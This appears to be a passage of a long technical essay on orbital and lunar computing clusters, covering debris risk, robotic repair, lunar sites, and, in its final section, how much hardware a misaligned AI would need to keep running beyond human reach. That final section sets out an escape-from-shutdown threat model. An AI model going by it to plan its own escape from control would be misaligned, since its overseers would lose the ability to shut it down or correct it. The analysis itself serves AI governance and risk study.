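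The danger to any one satellite is much smaller. One collision every 2.5 days is 146 a year. If each involved two of the roughly 16,000 working satellites, a satellite would have a 1.8 percent chance of colliding in the first year, or about 0.4 percent with the smaller distances. Both figures are well below the 9 percent of accelerators that would fail anyway. But with a million satellites in the same volume, each could collide once every one to four years on average, even before counting new fragments. SpaceX's satellites would be spread over a wider range of altitudes, which lowers the risk, but their larger size raises it.

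An AI cut off from Earth might keep avoiding collisions until its propellant ran out. Gopalan and Honnappa report that Starlink satellites already plan maneuvers without human involvement and that SpaceX has built a satellite-based system for tracking debris.

Air resistance then limits how long the satellite stays up. A Starmind satellite with the mass and area SpaceX gives would fall from 650 km in about two years, from 800 km in about 15 and from 1,000 km in about 90. These estimates assume average solar activity and a tumbling satellite with, on average, half its panel area facing the direction of flight. Keeping the panels edge-on to the direction of flight would extend these times considerably. An unattended cluster stays up longer in a higher orbit, but so do dead satellites and fragments.

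### Away from Earth

A cluster in deep space would need no avoidance maneuvers, because there is almost no debris there and the chance of encountering another spacecraft is negligible. Air resistance would never bring it down. Over ten years near Earth's distance from the Sun, the 3,700 m² array would have a 0.4 percent chance of being hit by a meteoroid of 1 cm or larger, compared with an 86 to 99 percent chance for debris of that size near 800 km altitude.

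Smaller meteoroids would still hit a machine in deep space. In May 2022 one permanently deformed part of a mirror segment on the James Webb Space Telescope, 1.5 million km from Earth, though the telescope still performed better than its requirements. The reference cluster's radiator would still take about seven hits from meteoroids of at least 1 mm in ten years. A deep-space machine therefore also needs armored tubes and separate loops, but its designers can plan for a hazard that does not grow with the number of satellites around Earth.

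## What robots have repaired in orbit so far

Without a crew, a cluster that carries spare parts needs a robot to install them. Most of the successful robotic work in orbit has been on equipment designed for robots to work on, and people on the ground directed much of that work.

### Inspection, docking and towing

In 2024 ADRAS-J, a small satellite from the Japanese company Astroscale, approached a spent rocket stage and photographed it from about 15 meters away. TecnoAndroid's *Isar Aerospace, Spectrum in orbita* notes that this is rare for a private company, because the stage had nothing to help another spacecraft find or approach it. Controllers approved each step of the approach, but ADRAS-J backed away on its own when its software detected a problem.

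Astroscale's next missions have not flown yet. ADRAS-J2 is supposed to grab the same rocket stage and remove it from orbit, and ELSA-M is supposed to bring down a OneWeb communications satellite. Another inspection satellite, ISSA-J1, should launch in 2027, according to sorae's *アストロスケールと郵船ロジスティクスが提携 デブリ観測衛星「ISSA-J1」をインドの射場へ輸送* (2026).

Northrop Grumman's two Mission Extension Vehicles have docked with working satellites. Each vehicle slides a probe into the nozzle of the satellite's main engine, clamps on and steers the pair with its own thrusters. The first docked with the communications satellite Intelsat 901 in February 2020, nearly 19 years after the satellite's launch, and gave it five more years of service. The second docked with Intelsat 10-02 in April 2021 while it was relaying customers' signals. The vehicles guided themselves in but paused at set distances until controllers told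 them to continue. Neither satellite had a docking port, but both could hold steady during docking.

A dead satellite is harder to capture because it can't hold itself still. China's Shijian-21 captured a dead Beidou navigation satellite in 2022 and towed it out of the way, Breaking Defense reports. China has published little about how much of that work people directed.

A tow can keep a computing satellite in its orbit after its propellant runs out, but it doesn't fix anything inside.

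### Refueling

Russian Progress cargo ships have refueled space stations since 1978, through pipes that connect when the ship docks. In 2007, Orbital Express became the first American mission to refuel one uncrewed spacecraft from another. The mission, launched by the US defense research agency DARPA, paired a servicing craft of about 1,100 kg with a 224 kg client satellite built for servicing. Leinz's *Orbital Express Summary* reports 15 propellant transfers with varying levels of autonomy.

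China may have refueled a satellite in geostationary orbit. China in Space's *China Appears to Have Refueled a Geostationary Satellite in World-Leading Test* infers from tracking data that Shijian-25 docked with Shijian-21 in July 2025 and that the pair made a joint engine burn in August. But tracking can't show whether any fuel moved between them, and China has not said. At a 2021 air show, the maker of both satellites advertised a tanker that could carry 1.3 tons of fuel. At the company's figure of about 50 kg per satellite per year, a full load would keep 26 satellites going for about a year.

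The US Space Force plans its own refueling demonstration in geostationary orbit in 2027. An Astroscale vehicle will refuel a test satellite with fuel from a commercial depot, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force Plans First GEO Refueling Demo in 2027* (2026). Regular refueling would start in 2032. SatNews' *I Can’t Refuel You. I’m Sorry* (2026) reports that servicing companies still had not agreed on a common connector in October 2026, so satellite builders have to guess which company will service their satellites.

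### Modules built for replacement

Orbital Express is also the closest precedent for swapping computing hardware. Its robotic arm made eight transfers in total, moving a battery and a working computer, each in a standard box with its own connectors. A Boeing press release published by SpaceNews (2007) called the first fuel and battery transfers autonomous, but exl.pages.dev's *Orbital Express*, an encyclopedia article, says they took place at the lowest levels of autonomy. Both can be true if the spacecraft carried out each step itself but waited for approval from the ground.

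Dextre, a two-armed Canadian robot on the International Space Station, replaced a faulty circuit-breaker box in 2011 and moved batteries of nearly 200 kg each in 2017. Controllers on Earth operate it. Those in Canada alone support more than 100 days of work a year for Dextre and the station's large robotic arm, Canadarm2, according to *The critical robot arm on the ISS isn't working properly* (2026).

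### Hardware nobody meant to open

Astronauts have made far more difficult repairs in orbit than any robot has. In May 2009 they opened a failed spectrograph on the Hubble Space Telescope to replace a circuit board. The spectrograph's designers had not expected anyone to open it in space, and more than 100 small screws held its cover. A bolt on a handrail would not turn, so astronaut Mike Massimino tore the handrail off by hand. NASA had considered sending a robot to service Hubble instead of astronauts, but an expert panel concluded in 2004 that the robot was unlikely to be ready in time.

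Dextre has practiced some of the same skills on a test box outside the station. In the Robotic Refueling Mission of 2013, it cut thin safety wires, unscrewed caps and pumped 1.7 liters of ethanol through the kind of valve that technicians normally use on the ground before launch. Operators on Earth directed the work after practicing on an identical box. A later experiment was meant to transfer liquid methane, but its cooling system failed in 2019 and the methane had to be released into space.

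NASA's OSAM-1 mission would have used these skills to refuel a real satellite, Landsat 7, which has no refueling port. NASA decided to cancel the mission in February 2024, citing technical, cost and schedule problems and the industry's move away from refueling satellites not built for it, which left the project without a committed partner. According to the American Institute of Physics, Congress had already provided about $1.5 billion, and the estimated total cost had passed $2 billion. NASA's inspector general had blamed many of the difficulties on poor performance by the main contractor, Maxar. The cancellation therefore doesn't prove that the task is impossible, but adding a standard port before launch is much cheaper.

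A cheaper attempt to help a satellite that wasn't designed to be serviced failed in 2026. NASA's Swift telescope was sinking toward the atmosphere, and in September 2025 the agency gave the startup Katalyst Space $30 million to build LINK, a three-armed spacecraft that would grab Swift and raise its orbit. LINK launched on 3 July 2026. After about a week, a switch in the power supply to its reaction wheels failed. Later, a thruster valve stopped responding and the craft began to spin, and then another power switch failed (Smith, *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*, 2026). LINK unfolded its arms but got no closer to Swift than about 12 km. It fell out of orbit on 25 September, and Swift followed on 4 November.

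LINK failed because of a valve and some switches, so it never tested whether it could hold on to Swift. These are ordinary parts of the kind a repair robot might need to replace.

The most capable repair robot so far, the Mission Robotic Vehicle, launched on 21 July 2026 and is still travelling to geostationary orbit. It carries two arms from DARPA's Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites (RSGS) program. The trip takes about a year, according to DVIDS's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit* (2026), so the vehicle had serviced nothing by the end of 2026. Its planned tasks include inspecting satellites, fixing mechanical faults and attaching upgrades. NASA (2026) says it will install propulsion pods on satellites with support from human operators. The pods attach to the outside, so the vehicle's first jobs will not involve opening a satellite.

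Hubble may be the next test of robotic servicing. It has no engine, runs on one gyroscope with one in reserve, and will fall out of orbit in 2033 or 2034 if nobody intervenes. On 29 October 2026, NASA asked companies for ways to raise, service or deorbit it by 2032, according to Freedom Bunker's *NASA’s Swift Telescope’s Journey Ends After Failed $30 Million Rescue* (2026).

### Assembly

Robots have moved large parts of space stations into place, but usually with a crew nearby. In May 2015 controllers on Earth used Canadarm2 to move a storage module of about 10 tons from one port of the International Space Station to another. Motorized bolts fastened the module to the new port, and the crew then connected the cables and air hoses by hand.

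OSAM-1 would also have assembled a 3-meter antenna from separate pieces with a robotic arm, but that work was cancelled with the rest of the mission. A cluster that launches complete and unfolds in orbit does not need assembly, but enlarging a cluster or rebuilding one from the working parts of several would.

### Replacing one accelerator tray

Accelerators in a modern rack sit in trays that slide in and out. The table lists each step in replacing a tray and the closest thing to it that anyone has done in space.

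| Step | Closest precedent in space | Has a robot done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty tray | Software diagnoses faults on many spacecraft | No robot needed |
| Reach and uncover it | Dextre removed wires and caps from a test box | Yes, on practice hardware |
| Disconnect and reconnect power and data | Orbital Express swapped a battery and a computer | Yes, with special connectors |
| Disconnect and reconnect coolant | Orbital Express connected fuel lines | Not with a cooling loop |
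| Pull out and carry the tray | Dextre moved station batteries | Yes |
| Test the new tray | Controllers routinely test replaced parts by radio | No robot needed |
| Store spares for years | The space station keeps spares outside | Yes, but not accelerators |

Nobody has combined all these steps for a liquid-cooled computer. The coolant step is the riskiest, because a leak can shut down every other tray on the loop. When astronauts replaced the space station's ammonia pump in 2010, a connector stuck and leaked on the first spacewalk, and they had to finish removing the pump on a second spacewalk.

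Some of Nvidia's liquid-cooled data center racks already have features that would help a robot replace a tray. One push connects the tray to power, coolant and the links between GPUs, and spring-loaded valves close the coolant lines when the tray comes out. A version for orbit would also need a handle the robot can grip, visual markers, and guides that tolerate a few millimeters of misalignment. Spare trays should be filled with coolant before they are installed, or they would let gas into the coolant loop.

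Another design avoids coolant connectors by pressing each tray against a permanently installed cold plate, but the temperature drops across the joint. For a 5-kilowatt tray and a plate 35 cm square, with a soft filler between them that carries 2,000 watts per square meter for each degree of difference, the drop would be 20 °C. To keep the chips no hotter than they would be without the joint, the radiator would have to run at 40 °C instead of 60 °C, and the reference cluster's edge-on panel would have to grow from 870 to 1,150 m².

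### Robots in data centers on Earth

Robots have loaded tape cartridges in data centers for decades. In 2021 the Chinese company Alibaba said one of its robots could find and replace a failed hard drive in a few minutes. Microsoft researchers have since worked on robots that unplug, clean and reseat optical transceivers. In orbit, the same kinds of repair could keep a bad connector from putting an accelerator out of service.

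These robots work in aisles with good light, gravity and technicians who can free a jammed gripper. Drives are also easier to replace than liquid-cooled trays because they have no coolant lines. A cluster's builder could rehearse the whole tray replacement on the ground thousands of times before launch. A robot that needs human help once in a hundred replacements in rehearsal would be unsuitable for a site without humans, because with about 94 accelerators to replace each year, it would get stuck about once a year.

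An AI on board could direct a robot without radio delay and do much of the work of Dextre's operators. Military Embedded Systems' *Robotic satellite-servicing vehicle and life-extension spacecraft launched by Northrop Grumman* (2026) reports that the new servicing vehicle carries processors for future AI operations, but nobody has yet shown an AI making an unplanned repair in orbit.

### Robots wear out too

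On 27 May 2026 a wrist joint on Canadarm2 failed after 25 years in space. Two astronauts replaced it on 30 June in a spacewalk of more than seven hours, according to CBS News' *Spacewalkers successfully replace broken "wrist" joint in space station's robot arm*. They first had to remove the arm's hand and two healthy joints to reach the failed one. The new joint came from a platform outside the station that held two spares. NASA plans to have the failed joint repaired on Earth.

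A cut-off cluster would need at least two robots that can repair each other. Dextre did a limited version of this in 2014, when it replaced cameras on the International Space Station's robotic system. Replacing a robot's joint is much harder, and the robots would also need their own spare parts.

### What a 50 percent stock of spares achieves

Suppose the reference cluster launches with 1,000 working accelerators and 500 spares. If robots replace each failed accelerator at once, with *S* spares for *N* positions and attrition *a*, the stock lasts

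t = (S/N) / −ln(1 − a)

With 500 spares and 9 percent attrition, the cluster stays at full strength for 5.3 years. It then declines as it would have from the start without spares.

The table compares this with less favorable cases. The last row has no robot, and all 1,500 accelerators run from the first day.

| | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spares | 624 | 389 | 152 |
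| 500 spares, robot never fails | 1,000 | 642 | 250 |
| 500 spares that fail at 3% a year in storage | 992 | 619 | 241 |
| 500 spares, robot has a 10% chance of failing each year | 910 | 579 | 225 |
| 1,500 running from the start | 936 | 584 | 227 |

A single robot with a 10 percent chance of failing each year does slightly worse on average than connecting all 1,500 accelerators from the start. The robot has a 43 percent chance of failing before it has used up the spares. If there are two such robots and either can do the whole job, the chance that both fail in that time is 18 percent. Connecting all the accelerators from the start needs no robot, but it requires 1.5 megawatts of power and cooling at the beginning.

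The spares would also run out faster if the robot had to replace several GPUs at once. In several of Nvidia's racks, each tray holds four GPUs. If the 500 spares came in 125 trays and the robot replaced a tray whenever one of its GPUs failed, the spares would last only about 16 months, and most of the GPUs it removed would still work. The robot could leave a tray in place until several of its GPUs had failed, but the cluster would then run below full strength. Trays with one GPU each would avoid the waste but would need four times as many connectors, each of which can leak or stick.

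## Computing sites on and under the Moon's surface

Lunar soil or rock can shield a computer on the Moon, so the shielding doesn't have to be launched. The computer needs no propellant to stay in place, and there is hardly any debris to hit it. But most of the surface is dark for two weeks at a time, and the ground near the equator is hotter than boiling water at noon.

### Four kinds of site

The Sun takes 29.5 days to go once around the lunar sky. It passes nearly overhead at the equator but stays close to the horizon at the poles, so some polar ridges get sunlight for most of the year and the floors of some nearby craters never get any. Lava tubes are tunnels left by flowing lava, and a pit forms where a tube's roof collapses.

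| | Equatorial plain | Polar ridge | Permanently shadowed crater | Lava tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 112 °C at noon, −178 °C before sunrise | About 50 °C on sunlit slopes, below −100 °C in shade | Mostly below −160 °C | About 17 °C near one opening |
| Sunlight | Two weeks on, two weeks off | Over 80% of the year at the best spots | None | None |
| View of cold sky | Wide, but with the Sun overhead at noon | Wide, with the Sun at the edge | Wide, apart from the crater walls | None |
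| Direct radio link to Earth | Always on the near side, never on the far side | About half of each month | Usually blocked | Needs an antenna on the surface |
| Evidence | Landers and orbiters | Mostly orbiters | Mostly orbiters | Orbiters only |

The equatorial temperatures come from *Global regolith thermophysical properties of the Moon* (Hayne, Bandfield and colleagues, 2017), which used data from an infrared instrument on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. Polar ground is less uniform. India's Chandrayaan-3 lander pushed a thermometer into the soil at about 69 degrees south, and ISRO's *India Bags Credit First Ever In Situ Measurement* reports that surface temperatures there vary strongly within a few meters. A map made from orbit could therefore give a builder the wrong temperature for the exact spot where a lander comes down.

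The lava tube is the least certain site. NASA reports that about 16 of more than 200 known pits are probably collapsed lava tubes. Using orbital measurements and a computer model, scientists found that the shaded part of a pit in Mare Tranquillitatis stays near 17 °C. Another team's 2024 reanalysis of radar data suggests that a cave extends at least tens of meters from the bottom of that pit.

NASA expects the cave to be as warm as the shaded part of the pit, but nobody has measured its temperature. Far from the opening it could be colder, because the soil about a meter down at two Apollo sites averages around −20 °C. The Moon's interior would add little warmth. *First robotic attempt to measure heat flow of the Moon* (Nagihara, Zacny and colleagues, 2026) gives an early estimate of 13 to 14 milliwatts of heat per square meter, from a probe that landed in 2025.

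### Why burying a computer doesn't cool it

Lunar soil is a powder with a vacuum between its grains, so heat crosses it very slowly. *Revised lunar heat-flow values* (Langseth, Keihm and Peters, 1976) derives a conductivity of 0.009 to 0.013 watts per meter per degree from years of temperature readings at two Apollo sites. *Thermophysical properties of the regolith on the lunar far side* uses data from China's Chang'e-4 lander and gives a similar value of 0.0085 at a depth of one meter, though this counts only conduction through contact between grains. Dense volcanic rock conducts heat roughly 200 times as well as lunar soil.

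The heat that a deeply buried sphere loses once temperatures have settled is

Q = 4πkrΔT

Here *k* is the soil's conductivity, *r* is the sphere's radius, and Δ*T* is how much hotter the sphere is than the soil far away. Take a container 1 meter across at 60 °C, in soil at −20 °C with a conductivity of 0.01:

Q = 4π × 0.01 × 0.5 × 80 = 5 watts

A single accelerator produces 1,000 watts of heat. To lose that much at the same temperature, the container would have to be 200 meters across. Cool soil would absorb heat faster at first, about 50 watts after one day, but the rate would fall as the nearby soil warmed.

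Solid rock in a lava tube is a better heat sink, but if the reference cluster released its megawatt into a closed cavern 100 meters across, the walls would warm from 17 to 60 °C in about three months. Even in a longer tube, which would heat up more slowly, a cluster meant to last for decades would need a radiator outside.

On the Moon, gravity could circulate the coolant. If the radiator sits higher than the computer, coolant vapor rises to it, condenses and flows back down without a pump. About 124,000 sealed tubes along the Trans-Alaska Pipeline have kept the ground frozen this way since 1977. Engineers would have to test the design for the Moon, because lunar gravity is a sixth of Earth's and a loop for a cluster would be much larger than those tubes. If it works, it could eliminate the pump, which is one of the parts most likely to stop a cluster in orbit.

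### Radiators on hot, dusty ground

An upright radiator works well in orbit but badly on a lunar equatorial plain at noon, because ground at 112 °C fills half of each face's view. Even with its edge to the Sun, a panel cooler than about 48 °C would absorb more heat than it emitted. A horizontal panel that faces the sky and is insulated underneath avoids the heat from the ground, but it receives full noon sunlight and can radiate from only one face.

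Dust makes the flat panel less effective because lunar soil absorbs about 88 percent of sunlight, compared with about 9 percent for fresh white paint. The table shows the panel area the reference cluster needs at 60 °C, counting only the extra sunlight that the dust absorbs. The comparable area in orbit is 870 m².

| Panel | Clean | A quarter covered by dust | Half covered by dust |
|---|---|---|---|
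| Upright, equator at noon | 5,700 m² | 7,000 m² | 9,100 m² |
| Flat, equator at noon | 2,000 m² | 4,200 m² | Can't shed the heat |
| Flat, near a pole | 1,600 m² | 1,600 m² | 1,600 m² |

Near a pole, sunlight only grazes a flat panel, so the darkness of any dust on it hardly matters. A continuous layer would still insulate the panel, however. With the soil properties that Hayne and colleagues use, 0.1 mm of dust would make the dust's outer surface about 20 °C cooler than the panel, so the panel would need almost 30 percent more area to shed the same heat.

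Dust settles slowly where nothing disturbs it. Apollo astronauts left mirrors on the Moon that reflect laser pulses back to Earth, and in 2014 a team at the University of California, San Diego, estimated that dust covered about half of the mirrors' surface after some 40 years. A flat radiator at the equator could therefore collect enough dust to become useless at noon while a long-lived cluster was still running. This would happen much sooner if spacecraft landed nearby, because their exhaust sprays soil over long distances.

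Lunar dust also harms moving parts. Its grains are sharp because no wind or water has rounded them, and they cling to surfaces. On the Apollo missions, dust stiffened spacesuit joints within days and kept some sample boxes from sealing. A repair robot would carry the same dust to every coolant connector it opened. To prevent this, a builder could keep the connectors in a closed shelter, with one robot that stays inside and another that works outside.

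### Radiation on and under the surface

Chang'e-4 made the first measurements of radiation on the Moon's surface that track the dose over time and include neutrons. *First measurements of the radiation dose on the lunar surface* (Zhang, Wimmer-Schweingruber and colleagues, 2020) reports 13.2 micrograys an hour in silicon, behind the equivalent of about 3.5 mm of aluminum. That is about 12 rad a year, a thirteenth of the dose Google estimates for its planned orbit, even though Google's estimate assumes a thicker shield. At this rate, a chip would take about 170 years to reach 2,000 rad, the dose at which memory began to behave irregularly in Google's tests.

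Zhang and colleagues took their measurements during a quiet phase of the Sun, when cosmic rays are strongest, and no solar storm occurred. A storm that delivered 50 rad in open space would add about 25 rad on the Moon, because the ground blocks half the sky. Cosmic rays take two years to deliver that dose there.

At Google's error rate per rad, the reference cluster would have about two silent errors a day on the Moon instead of 24 in orbit. The real number is probably higher, because heavy cosmic rays cause more errors per rad than the protons in Google's test.

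Neutrons and gamma rays contributed about a quarter of the dose. They form when cosmic rays break up nuclei in the soil, so a shallow covering of soil does not remove them. Zhang and colleagues cite Apollo 17 measurements in which the number of slow neutrons increased with depth down to roughly 80 cm, or about 150 grams of soil per square centimeter. Slow neutrons can flip bits in chips that contain boron-10. The choice of region makes a smaller difference. *Global dose distributions of neutrons and gamma-rays on the Moon* (Naito, Kusano and Kodaira, 2023) estimates from a model that the neutron dose is up to 22 percent higher on iron- and titanium-rich volcanic plains than in the least affected regions.

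One meter of packed soil stops protons of up to about 600 MeV, which includes nearly all solar particles. Deeper down, the remaining particle showers weaken by a factor of about 2.7 every 90 cm. Assuming, pessimistically, that the dose at one meter is still 12 rad a year, it would be about 1 rad a year under 3 meters and 0.1 rad under 5 meters. A lava tube under tens of meters of rock would receive almost no dose. Burial therefore protects a computer well from radiation, as long as the computer stays connected to a radiator above ground to shed heat.

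### The two-week night

The reference cluster would need 354 megawatt-hours of stored energy to run through an equatorial night. Batteries with that capacity would weigh about 2,400 tons, compared with 16 tons in a low orbit with regular eclipses. A nuclear reactor could supply the power instead, but NASA's planned lunar reactor would provide only a fiftieth of what the cluster needs.

Shutting the cluster down at sunset is the cheaper option, but it would cut the computing done each year by about half. If the accelerators failed only while running, half of them would fail within 15 years instead of seven, so the cluster would do the same total computing over a longer time.

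The computer also has to stay warm enough to restart, and the soil helps because it conducts heat poorly. A buried sphere 5 meters across, with room for all 14 racks, would lose only about 13 watts through the soil if it stayed at 20 °C. Pipes and cables would probably lose more, but even if the loss reached 100 watts, a 240 kg battery would replace that heat through the lunar night. The cooling loop would need a valve to stop heat from escaping to the radiator, and if the valve stuck open, the computer would freeze.

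Polar ridges avoid most of this problem because their dark periods typically last days rather than weeks. Even so, running the whole cluster through a four-day shadow would require 640 tons of batteries. Solar panels there have to stand upright and turn once a month to follow the Sun. Fixed panels all around a mast could be used instead, which would eliminate the motor but require about three times as many cells. This is affordable with cheap silicon. In a shadowed crater, power would have to come from a reactor or through a cable from the rim, which is often several kilometers away and far above the floor.

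### How long landers have lasted

| Machine | Heat at night | Working life |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 12 instruments, 1969 | Plutonium generator | Nearly 8 years, until NASA switched them off |
| Chang'e-3 lander, 2013 | Plutonium | Reportedly still working in 2020 |
| Chang'e-4 rover, 2019 | Plutonium | Drove for about 5 years |
| Chandrayaan-3, 2023 | None | 12 days |
| SLIM, 2024 | None | Survived three nights |
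| Odysseus, 2024 | None | One week |
| Blue Ghost, 2025 | None | Two weeks |
| Athena, 2025 | None | About a day |

The machines that lasted for years were heated by plutonium. Both Chinese missions hibernated through the lunar nights, while the Apollo 12 instruments kept running on about 70 watts. The landers without plutonium heat were mostly built for a single lunar day, so their short lives are little guide to how long a better-equipped machine could last. Japan's SLIM survived three nights, although its designers had not planned for any.

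Plutonium also exposes the electronics to radiation. Chang'e-4's generator and heaters gave its radiation detector about 40 percent as large a dose as the lunar environment did, which is still very little for chips. Zhang and colleagues subtracted that dose from their results.

Landing could also disable the hardware before it ever runs. Odysseus, the first private spacecraft to land softly on the Moon, came down too fast, broke a leg and tipped over, which blocked its main antenna, according to Scientific American's *Private ‘Athena’ Moon Lander and NASA ‘Trailblazer’ Launch* (2025). Athena, from the same company, also ended up on its side. A similar fall could crack a computer's radiator or point it at the ground.

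### Lonestar and the plans of 2026

Athena carried a data-storage device from the Florida startup Lonestar Data Holdings. The device was the size of a hardback book, according to Gazeta's *Os planos para colocar data centers na Lua*. It used solar power, and its drives had no active cooling, according to Antena 3's *O companie vrea să pună un centru de date pe Lună*. *Lunar Data Center Demonstrates Success on Journey to the Moon* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the device passed its tests on the way to the Moon.

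On 6 March 2025 Athena landed about 250 meters off target in a cold crater near the south pole, and its operator declared it dead the next day. Lonestar said its device was the only payload to survive, according to FOX 13 News' *Lunar data center intact despite lunar lander's botched landing* (2025). The claim is hard to check because a device without power can't show that it still works. Other payloads also operated briefly after the landing. The mission showed that a small storage device can work on the trip to the Moon, but not whether one can operate long-term on the surface.

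Lonestar still plans data centers in lunar orbit by 2028 and on the surface by the early 2030s, according to Fox Business' *Data centers in outer space emerge as solution*. In May 2026, Lonestar announced an agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center. *Lonestar signs NASA Space Act Agreement* (Lonestar Data Holdings, 2026) describes the first work as technical collaboration and concept evaluation, and mentions no new flight to the surface.

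HPE's next space computer is closer to an AI machine, with a small GPU, a low-power processor and a terabyte of storage on a board about 25 cm long. It has no fan and passes its heat to a metal plate on a rover. Tom's Hardware's *HPE says it will run the first supercomputer benchmarks on the Moon* gave the last quarter of 2026 as the planned launch date. The computer is supposed to run language models near the Moon's south pole, which would test how well real hardware stays cool and withstands dust, though it would use only a tiny fraction of a megawatt.

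Elon Musk has proposed a lunar base that would build and launch data centers. Blaze Media's *Elon Musk announces plans for PERMANENT lunar city* gives the date as about 2030. Such a base would matter more to an isolated AI than any single lunar computer, because a factory could supply replacement parts. But making accelerators takes an industry that exists only on Earth, so a first factory would more plausibly make panels and structures.

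### What the Moon gains and loses

A lunar site avoids the debris collisions and slow fall toward the atmosphere that threaten a machine in a dawn-dusk orbit. The ground also holds the machine steady, so it needs no reaction wheels or thrusters. Meteoroids are still a hazard. A flat 1,600 m² radiator would take about seven hits from grains of 1 mm or larger in ten years, as many as the cluster's radiator in orbit.

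The lower radiation is a limited advantage, because ordinary hardware faults are probably a greater threat than radiation, even in a well-shielded low orbit, and would continue on the Moon. On an equatorial plain, the cluster would also lose half its running time and need a much larger radiator. Hardware in a shadowed crater would be easy to cool but would need power from outside the crater, and hardware in a lava tube would need both power and cooling from the surface.

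A polar ridge is the best of the four sites. With flat radiators, fixed solar panels and the accelerators under a few meters of soil, a cluster there could avoid most of the Moon's drawbacks. Robots could also reach every part of it by driving, without matching orbits or using propellant. But someone would first have to land the equipment upright, dig it in and connect it, and no one has done that with even one rack. Orbit is easier for a company that can keep launching satellites, but the ridge makes more sense for a cluster that has to last for decades, if its robots can withstand the dust.

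## How much computing a misaligned AI would need off Earth

A cluster in a dawn-dusk orbit or on a lunar ridge could keep running for years after its last delivery of parts. How much a misaligned AI could do in that time depends on how many accelerators each kind of work takes.

### Computing that nobody can reach

Plans for stopping a dangerous AI usually end with cutting the power to its data center. AI policy analyst Leicht (2026) argues that satellites remove this option. A government could still take their owner to court or shoot them down, but it would have few options in between. He worries about an AI improving itself on satellites that no plane, ship or tank can reach, and he wants governments to require remote shutdown systems before large amounts of AI hardware go into orbit.

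In *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026), the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma expects companies' orbital AI to escape the pressure that states can put on a data center on Earth, because inspectors can't board a satellite and courts can't seize one. The general worry isn't limited to space. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page on AI risk, argues that a capable AI could end up on computers that people would not switch off.

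Leicht himself names two weaknesses of such a refuge. Satellites are in plain view and can't sit in a bunker, so a country with antisatellite weapons could destroy them. They also wear out, which gives lasting influence to whoever controls the launch sites.

### The need for chip factories

An AI without people would have to repair and eventually replace its hardware. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, said in January 2026 that doing this on Earth would take robots that mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power plants. An AI that killed everyone before it could do all this would also doom itself. She thinks AIs could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

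In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will no longer need humans. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, gives a median estimate of 50 years and a less than 10 percent chance of it happening within 20. He doubts that robots will soon be durable and cheap to repair, and he thinks chip factories depend on knowledge their workers have never written down. Cotra answers that AI systems could learn such tasks by trial and error, and that companies have strong financial reasons to train them.

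Neither discusses orbit, where getting chips is harder because the AI could not salvage them from other data centers, as it could on Earth. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* doubts that even companies with access to rockets could realistically resupply a large orbital data center with parts.

A cluster without a chip factory will therefore eventually stop working, but that could take decades. None of these writers estimates how many accelerators the AI would need or how long they would last, and there are very few published figures for either. The estimates below are calculated from data on AI models on the ground, and most could be wrong by a factor of ten.

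### Four levels of capability

"Capable" could mean at least four things:

- One copy of the AI runs and can look after its own hardware.
- A thousand copies work on Earth through communication links, for example by writing software or corresponding with people.
- Ten thousand copies do research. Working around the clock, they put in as many hours as 42,000 people with 40-hour weeks.
- The AI trains a stronger successor.

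The numbers of copies are arbitrary, but the hardware needed is roughly proportional to them. Numbers matter because AIs with no more than human ability could still be dangerous if they outnumbered people, as Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues.

### Accelerators for running copies

The cluster first needs enough memory to hold the model. This estimate assumes that each accelerator in the reference cluster has 100 gigabytes of HBM, about as much as current Nvidia racks carry per kilowatt. The copies also need memory for the text they are working on, so the estimate adds memory equal to half the model's size.

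Speed sets the number of copies. Models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and one token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. If an accelerator can perform *F* operations a second and reaches a fraction *u* of that speed, the number of copies it can run is

copies = uF / (2Pr)

Here *P* is the number of parameters used for each token, and *F* is 4.2 × 10¹⁵, from van Berkel's figures for a current rack. The number of tokens each copy produces per second, *r*, is 100 throughout, which is much faster than people read.

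| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 200 billion | 1 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Bytes per parameter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Parameters used for each token | 20 billion | 50 billion | 250 billion |
| Share of peak speed | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Accelerators needed to hold the model | 2 | 8 | 75 |
| Copies per accelerator | 105 | 21 | 2.5 |

The leading AI companies rarely disclose the size of their models, so the middle column is based on open models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

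An accelerator that generates text reaches a low share of its peak speed because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 14,800 tokens a second from a server with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. Its model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the GPUs reached about 7 percent of their peak. Each user received about 20 tokens a second, and faster responses to each user lower the share. Long documents also lower it, since every copy keeps its own text in memory.

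A cluster that can run the AI at all can run a sizable team of copies, because all copies in a group of accelerators share one stored set of parameters. By the middle estimate, the eight accelerators that hold a single model could run about 170 copies.

The communication link is a small part of the requirement. A thousand copies, each generating 100 tokens a second, would produce about 3 megabits of text per second, less than a typical high-definition video stream. Distance is a greater constraint than bandwidth. Copies on the Moon could still hold a conversation with people on Earth, but a signal takes between 6 and 45 minutes to reach Mars and return, so copies on Mars could not do anything on Earth that requires a quick response.

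### Accelerators for training a successor

Training takes far more computing. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, gives xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To finish a run of *C* operations in time *T*, the AI needs

accelerators = C / (uFT)

Van Berkel reports that AI training on Earth runs at 40 to 70 percent of the hardware's peak speed. At 40 percent, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 19,000 accelerators six months.

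The size of the training run is the most uncertain part. Further training of an existing model might need a tenth as much computing. But Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading model at the end of 2026 would use about ten times as much as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That would take 190,000 accelerators, which is plausible because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest systems already had more than 100,000 chips.

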